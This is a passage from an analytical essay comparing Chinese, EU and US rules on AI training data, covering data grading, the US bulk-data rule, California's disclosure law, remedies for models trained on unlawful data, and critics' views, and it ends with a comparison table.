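China and the United States evidently have similar worries. Beijing lists vehicle flows around barracks and government offices as important data, and the Justice Department's rule covers any amount of precise location data from a published list of sensitive government sites. Both systems treat larger datasets as more dangerous. China's threshold for an export assessment of sensitive personal information is 10,000 people, the same figure the United States uses for health data. Both systems can also restrict a dataset even after the names are removed.

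The American and Chinese rules differ in how a company learns that its data is restricted. An American company compares its own data with thresholds in a federal regulation, and the duty applies without any notice. A Chinese exporter can often wait until a regulator has named its data as important. The American rule also leaves out data about things, such as grid loads and reserves of strategic materials, which makes up much of China's "important data" category. Export controls cover some technical data, but the United States publishes hourly electricity demand for each part of its grid, and European grid operators publish similar figures, while a provincial operator in China might have to guard such data.

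The US rule also covers trained models, which the Chinese grading standard does not mention. In one of the US rule's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data. If the subsidiary knows, or should know, that users can make the chatbot reproduce the records, licensing it to the parent company counts as a prohibited sale of the data. A Chinese regulator could apply the same test to the weights of a model fine-tuned on important data.

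The restrictions also affect Chinese developers. Lin notes that some North American research databases, including a large American cancer registry, now limit access from China. He treats this as a reason for China to build its own databases.

### California's disclosure law

California's law on training data transparency took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary of the data behind it, including data for systems released since 2022. The summary has to give:

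- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number and types of data points, which can be a range;
- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- the period of collection and any use of synthetic data.

The Ohio developer would have to disclose that it used hospital records, and perhaps name the hospitals. If it had properly de-identified the records, it could probably state that this dataset contained no personal information. Chinese filings include some of the same information but go only to the regulator.

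Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over its law requiring summaries of training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The federal government may also challenge it, since a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to contest state AI laws. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so its effect depends on whether the state or private plaintiffs sue over missing or vague summaries.

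### Five points of comparison

China's data grading rules mainly protect the state and the public, while other Chinese laws protect individuals. In the EU, the GDPR protects individuals, and the AI Act adds the goals of product safety and a common market. National security is left to the member states. US law protects individuals in certain sectors and, since 2025, has also protected the state by restricting foreign access to data about them. A leak of unpublished steel output figures could be treated as a threat to the national interest in China, but would more often be a trade secrets matter in the US or the EU.

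China, the EU and the US differ in who grades the data. In China, a company declares what it thinks is important data and a regulator confirms it. EU law already treats health data as special, so no official needs to assess the medical assistant's records. Companies in the EU judge for themselves whether an AI system is high-risk, and an outside body checks some of these systems. In the US, agencies mark their own information, but companies work out for themselves whether they hold enough data to fall under the bulk-data rule.

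**When the duty applies.** A Chinese developer must complete a filing before it launches a public chatbot, and any duties on important data apply as soon as it holds data confirmed as important. GDPR duties begin when a developer collects personal data. The EU requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold, but no EU or US regulator has to accept an ordinary chatbot before launch. In the US, most legal pressure comes after launch, from lawsuits and investigations. The AI Act generally exempts testing and development before a product reaches the market, and China's Interim Measures similarly exempt models that have not been offered to the public.

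Developers must show Chinese users the name of a service's model and its filing or registration number. They must publish a summary of its training data for European and Californian users. None of the three sets of rules requires them to publish the dataset itself or say how harmful a leak would be.

**What happens to a model trained on unlawful data.** European regulators have thought about this most. The EDPB distinguishes three cases:

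- If personal data remains in the model and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses it, regulators ask whether that company checked how the developer got the data. A hospital that bought the Lyon chatbot would therefore need to ask about its crawl.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original breach should not affect its later use.

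A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, by attack or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data and, in serious cases, the model itself. In November 2025, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to copyright when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

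In the United States, the remedy for misusing training data depends on who brings the case. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it had to destroy the pirated files but not its models. In China, the data administration's November draft would let developers keep their rights in a model built on faulty data if they accept their legal liability.

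### Defenders and critics

The security argument for China's system is plausible, because privacy laws do little about a dataset that endangers a country without identifying anyone. Shan and Zuo, whose university helped draft the national grading standard, argue that it improves data governance, fills gaps in national security and helps China respond to pressure from international rule-making. The American bulk-data rule suggests that Washington accepts at least part of this argument. Lin makes the main criticism, that companies cannot plan around a category most regulators have not defined. Secrecy around catalogues and filings also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials apply the rules fairly.

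Defenders of the GDPR value its effects inside companies. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), the law encourages firms to set up information governance systems, keep data use in-house and keep people involved in decisions. But its burden falls unevenly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that uniform duties weigh most heavily on small firms and that the largest users of data should have the heaviest duties. China's threshold of 10 million people follows that logic, but its grading of data by harm does not, because a start-up with one confirmed set of grid records has the same basic duties as a telecoms carrier.

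Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus moved in entirely the wrong direction for simplification. The privacy group noyb takes the opposite view in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), arguing that the AI clause would in effect presume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for chats from decades ago. It adds that American firms would gain most because they hold the most data.

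Critics and supporters disagree about whether the balancing test survives. Cornelißen thinks it does, because the clause refers to the existing provision that contains the test. That seems the better reading of the text, but a regulator would find it harder to rule against training that the law names as a possible legitimate interest. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's data protection supervisor objected to another part of the Commission's plan, a narrower definition of personal data, which the Council dropped.

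The American approach leaves developers the most room, and its defenders can point to the strength of the country's AI industry, though funding and access to chips also help explain it. Its weakness is that protection depends on who holds the data, so a diagnosis is strongly protected in a hospital's files but much less so in a chatbot's logs. The bulk-data rule has a similar gap. It blocks sales to Chinese buyers but doesn't prevent theft, and it leaves American brokers largely free to sell the same records at home.

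| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules mainly protect | The state and the public, with separate laws for personal information and content | The person, product safety and the common market | The person in some sectors; the state against six named countries |
| Who assigns the grade | The holder declares important data and a regulator confirms it | Legislators fix the categories and companies apply them | Legislators and agencies set the categories; companies count; agencies mark government information |
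| When duties apply | From holding confirmed important data; filing before a public launch | From collecting personal data; assessment before the sale of high-risk systems | When a hospital shares records or a company deals with a covered foreign party; otherwise mostly after launch |
| What developers must publish | The model's name and its filing or registration number | A summary of training content for general-purpose models | A summary of training data, in California |
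| A model trained on unlawful data | No settled rule; a draft would let the developer keep its rights | Deletion is possible; an anonymous model can usually stay in use | Deletion in some FTC cases; mostly damages in copyright cases |
| The medical assistant's crawl | General data, with strict content checks | Legitimate interest, with doubts about special categories | Few privacy limits; copyright risk |
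| The medical assistant's hospital records | Probably important data | Health data, banned without an exception | Protected until de-identified; still bulk data if a Chinese firm wants access |
| The medical assistant's chats | General data for now | Explicit consent | Little federal protection; some state laws; bulk data above 10,000 people |
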